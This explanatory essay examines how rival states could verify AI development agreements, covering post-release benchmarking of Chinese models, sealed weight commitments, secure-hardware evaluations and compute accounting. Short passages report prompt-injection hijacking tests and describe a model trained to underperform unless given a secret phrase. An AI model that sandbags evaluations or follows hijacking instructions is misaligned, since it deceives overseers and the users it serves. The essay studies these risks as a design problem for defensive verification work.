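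Hidden projects are difficult to find. AI research appears harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes of the past, because it needs little physical space beyond its chips and data centres. Scher lists 28 ways of checking restrictions on AI research, eight of them aimed at secret projects, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, international search warrants and sting operations. Scher also cites an estimate that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. No known way of checking could reliably find every group of chips that small.

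A secret project to build a frontier model would be easier to notice because it needs much more computing power. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at full scale, and researchers need that extra power to find out which ones work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking AI chips through the supply chain instead of hoping to discover secret data centres. For now a secret project also needs rare human experts. Scher estimates that there are perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, which is few enough for governments to watch. Watching them will help less if AI systems take over the research, since those systems are easy to copy and harder to find than people.

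Inspections might help if governments were willing to demand them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members request an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever requested such an inspection.

A government might not even know which systems to declare. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do. A model used only by its developer produces none of the user reports, independent research or press coverage that a public model attracts. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register themselves but not their internal systems. A proposed US federal law would let officials demand code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)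 also finds that policymakers know particularly little about systems used only inside companies.

A government could therefore submit an incomplete list in good faith. A rival that later discovered a missing model would have to decide whether the government had lied or a company had deceived both states. Baker and colleagues suggest that requiring governments to report breaches could help. A government should usually be able to discover a breach on its own territory before foreigners do, so failing to report one could suggest that it was complicit.

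Supporters of early access can reply that forcing a cheater to hide its model is useful. A company can let thousands of employees use a declared model, but every extra person who uses a hidden one might talk. If the treaty requires states to declare all their models, an informant needs to reveal only that an undeclared model exists. Without that requirement, someone would have to obtain the model and show that it exceeded the limit.

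The reply works only if the other side has a real chance of finding hidden models. The two sides would first need to create that chance, perhaps by accounting for all large-scale use of computing power. Until then, a leading state would give up part of its lead for early access, while a determined cheater could avoid the evaluators altogether.

### Which rules the argument defeats

The argument holds for a possession limit. Access after release can expose a careless state that puts a forbidden model on sale, but it cannot show that a careful state is complying. Granting access a month earlier hardly helps. Even access from a model's first internal use would miss models the state has not declared, so no testing schedule can verify a possession limit by itself.

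The argument does not work against a limit on release. Such a limit allows a state to keep a far more capable model internally, so evaluators need to know *P*, which they can measure, and not *M*.

Evaluators who get access only after release can also verify a duty to test before release, since every model the duty covers eventually becomes public. If the duty begins before internal use, they will never see the records of a model that is never released. The argument that access after release comes too late then applies almost as strongly as it does to a limit on possession.

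Governments that mainly fear what criminals or terrorists could do with a public model might be content with a release limit, but it would do nothing about dangers inside the developer. OpenAI's research model would have been within a release limit throughout the attack on Hugging Face, because the company never released it.

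## The case for accepting access after release

A government that needs to verify only a release limit can wait for access until the model is public, which places little burden on the model's owner. The argument below is a reconstruction, though governments have already gathered much of the evidence for it.

American and British officials test released Chinese models without any treaty. Several Chinese developers publish their weights, so evaluators can download a model and run it on their own servers without asking permission. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published several such evaluations.

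### Measuring a released model

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, in April 2026. CAISI used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The tasks in two of them are not public, which makes it much harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

To combine the results into one score, CAISI treated models like students and tasks like exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

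*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities from the test results on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about three times in four.

Negotiators could set a release limit on such a scale. If the limit were 1,000 points, GPT-5.5 would clearly exceed it and DeepSeek V4 Pro would clearly fall below it, even allowing for each model's 28-point margin of error. The parties would dispute Opus 4.6, because its range runs from 972 to 1,026. The treaty would need to state whether a model counts as over the limit when its range includes the limit.

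A score above the limit is also stronger evidence than a score below it, because better tools might later raise the same model's score. Evaluators with access after release can keep testing the model for as long as it remains available.

### Checking what a developer claims

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek could have created this impression without reporting any false scores. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science, where V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. But on PortBench, CAISI's non-public test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

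The same thing happened with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test that Z.ai could not have trained it on.

CAISI is hardly neutral. When NIST announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models, it quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that the report made clear "that American AI dominates". In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did badly. Under a treaty, both governments could agree on the benchmarks and exchange the full results.

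Evaluators can also test whether a model's safeguards work. The earlier evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. In one test, evaluators used malicious instructions to try to divert the models from their users' tasks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than the leading American models were.

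GLM-5.2 did better on a similar test, in which none of 31 publicly known attacks could hijack it. It also refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks, without an obviously malicious purpose, it refused none of them. A government that relied on the hijacking test alone would have greatly overestimated the safeguards.

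Such tests are less informative about a model with downloadable weights, because anyone who runs it privately can remove its safeguards. The results also may not apply to the developer's own service, so evaluators have to test that service to check claims about it. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did not test the version that Z.ai offers online, which could have extra filters.

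### How fast released models improve

Repeated tests show how quickly a rival's public models are catching up. Britain's AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It gave each model 70 short cybersecurity tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated computer networks without human help. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

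The table combines the British and American results. The lag is the time between the release of the Chinese model and that of the earlier American model it most resembled.

| Model | Tested by | Type of test | Closest earlier model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | United States | Overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | United Kingdom | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
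| GLM-5.2 | United States | Overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | United States | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | United Kingdom | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | United Kingdom | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two governments matched GLM-5.2 with the same American model using different cyber tests, which makes the result more convincing. AISI puts the current lag in cyber abilities at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

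The lag does not shrink with every release. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the same as V3.1. GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

Governments can use these figures to plan. If a closed American model reaches a dangerous level of cyber ability, defenders might have 4 to 7 months to prepare before a downloadable model matches it. However, AISI warns that the results do not predict whether open models will repeat the recent large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

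The tests say nothing about models that either country has kept back. CAISI's eight-month figure compares the best publicly released models of the two countries, and the lag between their best internal models could be longer or shorter. If American developers typically hold a model for *g*₁ months before release and Chinese developers for *g*₂ months, then:

internal lag = public lag + *g*₁ − *g*₂

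Suppose the public lag is eight months. If American companies waited six months before releasing a model and Chinese companies waited one, the internal lag would be 13 months. If the waits were reversed, it would be three months. A government that relied on the public lag could badly misjudge how much time it had.

### When late detection deters

The prospect of late detection discourages a breach only if the rival can show who is responsible and impose a penalty that outweighs the gain from the breach.

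Let *b* be what the violator gains each day that the forbidden model is on offer, and *T* the number of days before the rival forces its withdrawal. Let *K* be any gain that lasts after that. Let *q* be the chance that the rival detects the breach, proves it and responds, and *S* the cost of that response to the violator. Late detection then deters a breach if:

*q* × *S* > *K* + *b* × *T*

CAISI's reports give a rough idea of how long the testing takes. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and its report on Kimi K2 Thinking came out 36 days after release. The rival would need more time to agree on a response, but that time is left out of the example. In the example, the violator gains one unit a day and *q* is 0.9.

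| Lasting gain (*K*) | Penalty needed if testing takes 36 days | If it takes 22 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0, if withdrawal ends the whole benefit | More than 40 | More than 24 |
| 500, if much of the benefit survives | More than 596 | More than 580 |

Faster testing helps a lot when withdrawing the model ends the benefit. This resembles the case of a model that the developer sells as a service and can switch off. Faster testing makes almost no difference when most of the benefit is permanent, which is more like the case of a model with downloadable weights. AISI points out that the developer can neither monitor the users of such a model nor cut them off.

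Switching off a service does not undo everything people did with it either. A criminal who used it for a month to find flaws in a bank's software would still know about the flaws. The threat of a penalty can also discourage only the government and companies that might break the rule, not people who download a forbidden model and use it for attacks.

A staged release would make late access more useful. British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, before the company published its weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The model completed the simulated attack, "The Last Ones", in one of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that its safeguards did not block this kind of work. An agreement could require every developer to offer a new model only as a service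 for two months before publishing the weights. Evaluators working at CAISI's pace would then have their results while the developer could still decide not to publish.

Responsibility is usually easy to establish, because companies put their names on the models they release. It would be harder if someone uploaded the weights anonymously, since the government concerned could claim they had been stolen. A treaty could deal with this by making each state responsible for any model trained on its territory, however it became public.

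The rival also needs a penalty it is willing to use. It could release its own restricted models, tighten export controls or leave the agreement. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed either side to withdraw with three months' notice (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *New START Fact Sheet*, 2017). But a government that values the agreement may prefer to ignore a small breach, and a violator may count on that.

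### Missile tests under New START

New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, also offers a precedent for rivals sharing sensitive data after the event. The treaty committed both sides to exchange recordings of some of the *telemetry* from their long-range missile tests. Telemetry is the data a missile broadcasts during a test, such as its acceleration, its temperature and the times at which its stages separate. Engineers use it to judge how well the missile performs.

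The terms were very cautious. The two sides had to exchange data on an equal number of launches, up to five each per year. According to the US State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, they first agreed on the number, and then the country that had carried out the launches chose which ones to share. In practice, the treaty's joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, set the number at only one launch per country for every year from 2011 to 2018 in its yearly *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs*.

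The data also arrived late. The treaty's telemetry annex, which the U.S. Department of Defense publishes, required each side to hand over its recordings within 60 days of the commission's yearly decision. For launches in 2018, the commission made that decision on 11 April 2019. A country that used the full 60 days would hand over its recordings more than five months after a launch at the end of December 2018, or more than 17 months after one at the start of January 2018.

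Each side could encrypt the telemetry from any launch it did not intend to consider for the exchange. Neither side had to share data from the re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry the warheads. An AI agreement could similarly let the model's owner withhold test results that would reveal how to build a weapon.

However, neither country depended on telemetry to check the other's compliance. The treaty's main limits were 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. President Obama's letter to the Senate, included in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), lists the means of verification as these inspections, notifications, data exchanges and each country's own monitoring, which included satellites. Obama mentions telemetry separately,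 as a measure for "increased transparency".

Critics still thought the exchange was too small. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, argued that sharing only one launch a year set a bad precedent when Russia was expanding its nuclear forces and might break out of the treaty.

The 1991 START treaty resembles a limit on AI capability more closely than New START does. As the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010) explains, START restricted what missiles could do, including how much weight they could carry. Telemetry was therefore critical to verification, and both sides had to share recordings of every flight test. The protocol text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists gave them 50 days after each test to supply the information needed to interpret the recordings. New START did not limit the development of new missile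 types, so its negotiators could accept much less data.

Even 50 days after a test, START's data could arrive before a new type of missile entered service, because countries test missiles before they deploy them. By contrast, an AI evaluator who waits for public release starts after the model has been deployed. The two treaties show that rivals can agree to share data after a test, but not that such data can verify a limit if the owner chooses which tests to share.

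### If the public version is weaker

An owner could satisfy foreign evaluators with a weak public model while it keeps a stronger one. CAISI's tests of two Anthropic models show how large the difference can be. Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners, while Opus 4.8 was on sale to the public. In ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of the possible goals and Opus 4.8 achieved 38.1%. CAISI had switched off the separate filters on both models, so the filters did not cause the gap.

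The two models scored almost the same on other tests. On GPQA-Diamond, Mythos Preview scored 92.9% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, a difference within the margin of error. If Anthropic had not announced Mythos Preview, evaluators who tested only Opus 4.8 could not have known about the stronger model's extra hacking ability.

A release limit permits an owner to keep a stronger model for itself, though, so the objection matters mainly for a possession limit.

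A state could still get around a release limit if its companies gave the evaluators a weaker version than they gave customers. This is difficult with downloadable weights, because everyone receives the same file. If the model is offered as a service, evaluators could open ordinary accounts under other names and repeat some of the tests, although proving that two versions are identical is a separate technical problem. They would have to keep testing, because a developer can change a service at any time.

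A weak public version may also contain abilities that ordinary tests miss. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals removed, so its results may understate what a determined user could do. If the limit covers downloadable weights, evaluators should remove the refusals and try further training before declaring that a model complies. They can do this without the owner's help, but the public can download the same weights and start doing the same on the same day.

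## The case for checking an unreleased model without handing it over

A drawback of early access is that evaluators who test a model usually get to use it as well. A fourth position separates testing from use. Evaluators would check a model from its first day of internal use, but only through a secure computer or a person who had promised secrecy, so they would learn little more than whether the model complied. The full position is a reconstruction, though researchers have designed most of its parts and built a few.

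An owner might agree to have an unreleased model checked without handing it over, because a rival with free use of the model from 180 days before release could erase a 120-day lead. If the rival's developers could turn only 2% of those 180 days into progress, the loss would fall to 3% of the lead (*c* × *a* / *L* = 0.02 × 180 / 120).

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals. A test of the model achieves only one of them, so the position needs several mechanisms.

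| Subgoal | What the inspecting state must confirm | Mechanisms that could help |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The owner made and ran its declared models as it says | Sealed commitments; matching the tested model to the one in use |
| 1B | Those models have the required properties | Tests in a secure computer; evaluators bound to secrecy |
| 2A | Known data centres do no large undeclared work | Accounting for computing power |
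| 2B | There are no hidden data centres or large hidden groups of chips | Tracking AI chips |

### A fingerprint now, the model later

A *sealed commitment* lets an owner prove later which model it had on a certain date. It relies on a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. In practice, nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file or find a second file with the same fingerprint. Two states could use it like this:

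1. On day 0, the owner picks a long random number *r*, computes *h* = *H*(weights, *r*) and gives *h* to the rival.
2. The owner keeps the weights and *r*. The rival holds 64 characters that reveal nothing about the model's abilities.
3. On an agreed date, when the owner's lead is stale, the owner loads the weights and *r* into a computer that both sides trust.
4. The computer calculates *h* again. If the result matches the fingerprint from day 0, the evaluators test those weights.

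The random number protects the owner if the weights later become public. Without it, anyone could calculate the fingerprint of the published file and find out how long the owner had held the model back.

A match proves that the owner had exactly these weights on day 0, because changing a single weight would change the fingerprint. It does not prove that this was the owner's best model or that anyone used it. An owner could seal a weak snapshot and leave out a stronger one, or seal a hundred models and later open whichever looked most harmless. The treaty would therefore have to number the commitments, let the rival choose which ones to open, and treat a refusal as a breach. If each owner sealed its best model on the first of every month, the date of a commitment would not reveal an upcoming launch.

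Owners could seal test records in the same way. If an agreement required testing before internal use, the owner would file a fingerprint of the test report before its staff started using the model. When the owner later disclosed the report, a matching fingerprint would show that it existed before then, and evaluators could repeat the tests on the sealed weights to see whether the owner had reported the results honestly.

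The drawback is a long delay. If a model reaches the public six months after its first internal use, and the owner opens the commitment 120 days after that, the rival would wait 300 days to learn of a breach. In the earlier example of a violator who gains one unit a day, the penalty would have to exceed 333 units instead of 40 to deter the breach.

### Testing inside a sealed computer

Governments that cannot wait 300 days could test the model at once inside a *trusted execution environment*. This is hardware that encrypts its own memory, so that even the company operating the machine cannot read it, and that certifies which software it is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an owner and an evaluator can use one without showing each other anything:

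1. One side starts the machine. This gives it one special power, which is to switch the machine off.
2. Each side asks the chip for a signed fingerprint of all the software it is running. The chip signs with a key that comes from secret numbers burned in by the manufacturer. Each request includes a fresh random number, so nobody can answer with an old report.
3. Each side compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If they differ, it sends nothing.
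4. The owner sends in the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends in the questions and the scoring code, all in encrypted form.
5. Both sides approve the code. Either may hide parts of its code if the machine can confirm that those parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
6. The machine runs the test and gives the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

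Trask and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller and older models. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. They came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran this test, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran another with its own private questions. In 2024, Anthropic and the British institute had run a smaller trial with GPT-2, a very old model, and five rows of a biology dataset.

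The pilot protected Google's weights and the evaluators' questions, but it did not hide the model's abilities, because AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. A rival that received the answers could use them for distillation, so a treaty version would also have to score the answers inside the machine.

The partners also trusted each other more than rival states would. Google could not run the model with open-source code alone, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's own services signed and checked the reports on what the machine was running. Trask and colleagues list both as problems for future work. The test used only one chip, whereas a frontier model needs many.

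### How much a verdict reveals

Even a machine that reports only "pass" or "fail" tells the rival something. If a test has *N* possible results, the result carries on average at most

information = log₂ *N* bits

A pass-or-fail result has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. If the machine instead compares the model with seven ordered thresholds, there are only eight possible results, from "below all seven" to "above all seven", because a model that reaches the fifth threshold, for example, must also have reached the first four. The result therefore carries at most three bits, since log₂ 8 = 3.

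| What the evaluators receive | Possible results | Information at most |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail at one threshold | 2 | 1 bit |
| Level among seven ordered thresholds | 8 | 3 bits |
| Level among seven thresholds in each of four fields | 4,096 | 12 bits |
| A whole-number score from 0 to 1,000 | 1,001 | About 10 bits |
| 100 written answers of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits per character | Too many to list | 2.4 million bits |

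Three bits are far too few to copy a model, but they could matter to a government. They could show which of eight bands a model falls in, with the seven thresholds between bands set ten points apart on Epoch AI's index. At 15 points a year, ten points are eight months of progress, slightly more than the average Chinese lag of seven months. If the rival's best model fell in the same band as the owner's, the rival would not know which side was ahead. If the owner's model was two bands higher, the rival would know that it was well behind.

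The figures in the table are maximum averages, and the rival learns more from a surprising result. If the rival thought the owner had only a one in ten chance of exceeding the limit, it would learn about 3.3 bits from a failed test.

Repeated tests also reveal more. If the machine tested the owner's best model against a single threshold every month, the rival would learn from the first failure, to within a month, when the owner crossed it. If the owner's scores were rising by 15 points a year, the rival would also know the model's score at that moment to within about 1.25 points. Evaluators who could choose a new threshold each time would need three tests to place the model in one of eight bands. The treaty would therefore have to fix the thresholds and the number of tests in advance.

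An evaluator could also write a test whose result revealed something else about the model, such as whether it used a certain design. Baker and colleagues suggest that the approved program could let evaluators run the model but not read individual weights. The owner could also ask to see the tests, but could then more easily prepare the model for them.

Under a possession limit, the rival is entitled to know about a failed test, because it means the owner has exceeded the limit. A failure under a release limit could reveal a legal lead, so the machine could send the result to the owner alone. The owner would then show the rival a certificate only for a model that had passed and was ready for release, and the rival would not learn about the others. The pilot's software already allows the parties to send a result to only one side.

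### Abilities that the tests miss

A secret test is usually weaker. Human evaluators normally read a model's answers, notice where it nearly succeeded, and try again with better instructions or tools. They cannot do this if they receive only a single yes-or-no result. Scher and Thiergart also point out that a good evaluation may require training the model further or examining its internal activity. A secure computer could in principle allow both, but the two sides would have to agree on much more complicated code.

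The owner might also cheat, for example by training the model to do badly unless a request contained a secret phrase. A fixed list of questions would not expose this. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to rule out such deliberate underperformance in sufficiently advanced systems.

One possible remedy is to replace the human evaluator with an AI agent that works inside the secure computer. The agent could adapt its tests to the model's answers, and the operators could erase its memory before anything left the building. Scher and Thiergart imagine the two countries designing this "Evaluations Bot" together. But each side would have to believe that the other had hidden nothing in it, and Baker and colleagues think it is unclear when such agents will be reliable enough.

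Sealed commitments offer a simpler partial remedy. The machine would report its result now, and the evaluators would test the same weights again once the model no longer gave its owner a lead, this time reading every answer and using better tools. An owner who had tricked the first test would risk being caught by the second.

### Chips that one side does not trust

According to Trask and colleagues, the secure computer protects its users unless the company operating it and the chip manufacturer work together against them. Most business customers can reasonably assume that this won't happen. In an agreement between the United States and China, however, a government could order both companies to cooperate. A Chinese evaluator might suspect that an American chip would certify software it was not running. An American owner that had to use a Chinese chip might fear that the chip would be used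 to steal the model.

Today's chips might also fail without a conspiracy. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's products for confidential computing and related functions. Baker and colleagues cite both cases and add that manufacturers often cannot repair hardware faults after production. The UN Scientific Advisory Board writes that current chips probably could not keep information confidential against every attack a state could mount.

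The two sides could get around this by dividing the security work. Baker and colleagues describe a small "trusted cluster" in which the inspecting state supplies, operates and guards the chips, so it can trust the result. The model's owner controls the doors and cables and lets nothing out except the agreed result. Metal shielding around the room could block radio signals, so even a chip with a hidden transmitter would have difficulty leaking the weights. The owner would presumably also insist on destroying the storage afterwards.

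The model would have to run on the inspecting state's chips, so the owner might need to convert the model's code. A Chinese test of an American model, for example, could require adapting the model to Chinese hardware. This would take time, but it would require far less hardware than replacing every insecure chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

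### Matching the released model to the tested one

A verdict is of little use if the owner tests one model and releases another. Scher and Thiergart propose that the secure computer include a fingerprint of the model's weights and code in its signed result. The computers that later serve the public would produce signed fingerprints of what they were running, and the evaluators would compare these with the original. If the weights were downloadable, anyone could check them by calculating the fingerprint of the published file.

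Commercial services already allow some checks on a model without handing it over. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in protected hardware. Microsoft publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. Outsiders can check that a machine follows the policy without seeing the weights.

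However, fixing a small fault in a model, or compressing it to make it cheaper to run, completely changes its fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model between outside testing and release. They suggest a cryptographically secured *audit trail*, a dated record of each version and how it was made from the one before. The treaty could then allow small changes without a new test, if the two governments could agree on what counted as small.

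The certificate also has to cover the whole product. Fable 5 passes some requests to a weaker model, so a fingerprint of its main weights would not show whether the safeguards were working. The evaluators would also need fingerprints of the filters, the weaker model and the program that directs each request.

A signed report shows what one computer is running. To show that every customer gets the tested version, the owner would need to run the whole service on protected hardware, and customers' own software would need to check each machine before sending it a request. Repeating the tests through ordinary accounts would be simpler. Scher and Thiergart think this method could be ready within a year, but they have doubts about how well it would work against an owner trying to deceive the testers.

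### Evaluators who promise secrecy

People can investigate questions that nobody wrote into a test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a September 2026 essay that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported. OpenAI has promised something similar.

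The terms between Anthropic and METR resemble what a cautious government might ask for. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

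Another METR investigation at Anthropic, separate from this arrangement, showed how much secrecy can limit what readers are able to check. From August to October 2026, METR used internal data, including results from unreleased models, to study how quickly the company's models were improving. It published its report on 5 November. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster.

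A rival government, like those readers, would get a conclusion without being able to check the evidence. Competitors still learned something useful from the conclusion, because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The cuts kept Anthropic's methods secret but not its rate of progress. To protect both, a treaty would have to allow the evaluators to report only a verdict.

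METR also would not be an obvious choice for China, because being independent of Anthropic does not make it independent of the United States. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, funded by donations, and that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Baker and colleagues suggest that owners may trust a third party more than a rival's officials, but that a third party could take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. As a compromise, a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries.

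Six people may also be too few. The security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience.

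More evaluators would create more chances for a leak, and people cannot erase what they have learned. Scher and Thiergart mention inspectors who live on site and have little contact with their home country. That might be acceptable for a few weeks of testing, but good researchers would be hard to recruit for a permanent post.

### Accounting for computing power

None of these mechanisms reveals a model that the owner never declares. Inspectors could look for one indirectly by asking what every large group of AI chips had been doing:

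unexplained computing = total capacity − verified use

If the unexplained part is too small to train a forbidden model, the inspectors do not need to know what it was.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the treaty forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. In 90 days, the chips could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors could account for 95% of those, the remaining 3.9 × 10²⁵ would be too few for a forbidden run. But a cheater could spread a run over several quarters. If it used the unexplained 5% every day, it would pass the limit after about 231 days, so inspectors would have to carry the unexplained total over from one quarter to the next.

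Inspectors could verify the declared work by repeating random pieces of it in the trusted cluster and comparing the results. They could also measure the chips' power use. Baker and colleagues list signs of hidden work, such as declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow or chips that draw more power than those jobs need.

Honest owners might look guilty under this system because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an owner declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors who counted only the declared operations would find a third of the work unexplained. A cheater could also claim that the computation used for a hidden project was just repeated calculations.

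*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the data that enters and leaves a data centre instead. A device on the centre's external connections would calculate fingerprints of all this data and send only the fingerprints to the inspectors, while the owner kept the original data. Later, the inspectors would pick fingerprints at random, and the owner would have to bring the matching data to a secure facility and show that its declared work had produced it. Optical splitters would let the owner see everything the device sent to the inspectors, so neither side would have to trust the other's processor.

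If a share *p* of the records is false and the inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an owner that had falsified one record in a thousand. If the owner had falsified only one in ten thousand, the chance would fall to 27%. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre, which makes the method attractive for very large ones.

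However, the device would make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but would not make the work itself harder to do. Inspectors would have to guard the site against secret cables and transmitters, and replaying AI computations exactly is still a problem. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design for the device. They estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap materials.

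That proposal does not cover hidden data centres. To find them, inspectors would have to track the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, but chips already in use would be harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) starts from the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and would require verification of everything above that threshold. The paper covers specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary consumer chips could also be used to break an agreement.

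### How close the technology is

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart called secure methods for basic evaluations "nearly solved in theory", but doubted that existing hardware was secure enough for use between states.

| Mechanism | Estimated time until it is ready |
|---|---|
| Secure tests in a trusted execution environment | 1–4 years |
| Proof that the tested and released models match | 1–4 years |
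| Secure audit trails for model versions | 1–3 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | 1–6 years |
| Accounting for computing power | Less than 1 year |

The short estimate for accounting is misleading by itself, because the inspectors need a trusted data centre where they can repeat the declared work. The 2026 pilot suggests that the estimate for secure tests was reasonable for cooperating partners. It is much weaker evidence about rivals, because nobody in the pilot was trying to break the system.

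In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special verification hardware in data centres and build a mutually verified data centre for the confidential checks. Experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree widely about mechanisms built into the hardware. The most optimistic expect large-scale production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic think it is impossible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model still needs research and development.

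The case is therefore most convincing for a limit on release or a duty to test before release. Both sides would need one small trusted cluster and a way to match the tested model to the public one, but they would not have to search for hidden models. A limit on possession would require meeting all four subgoals, including the search for secret data centres.

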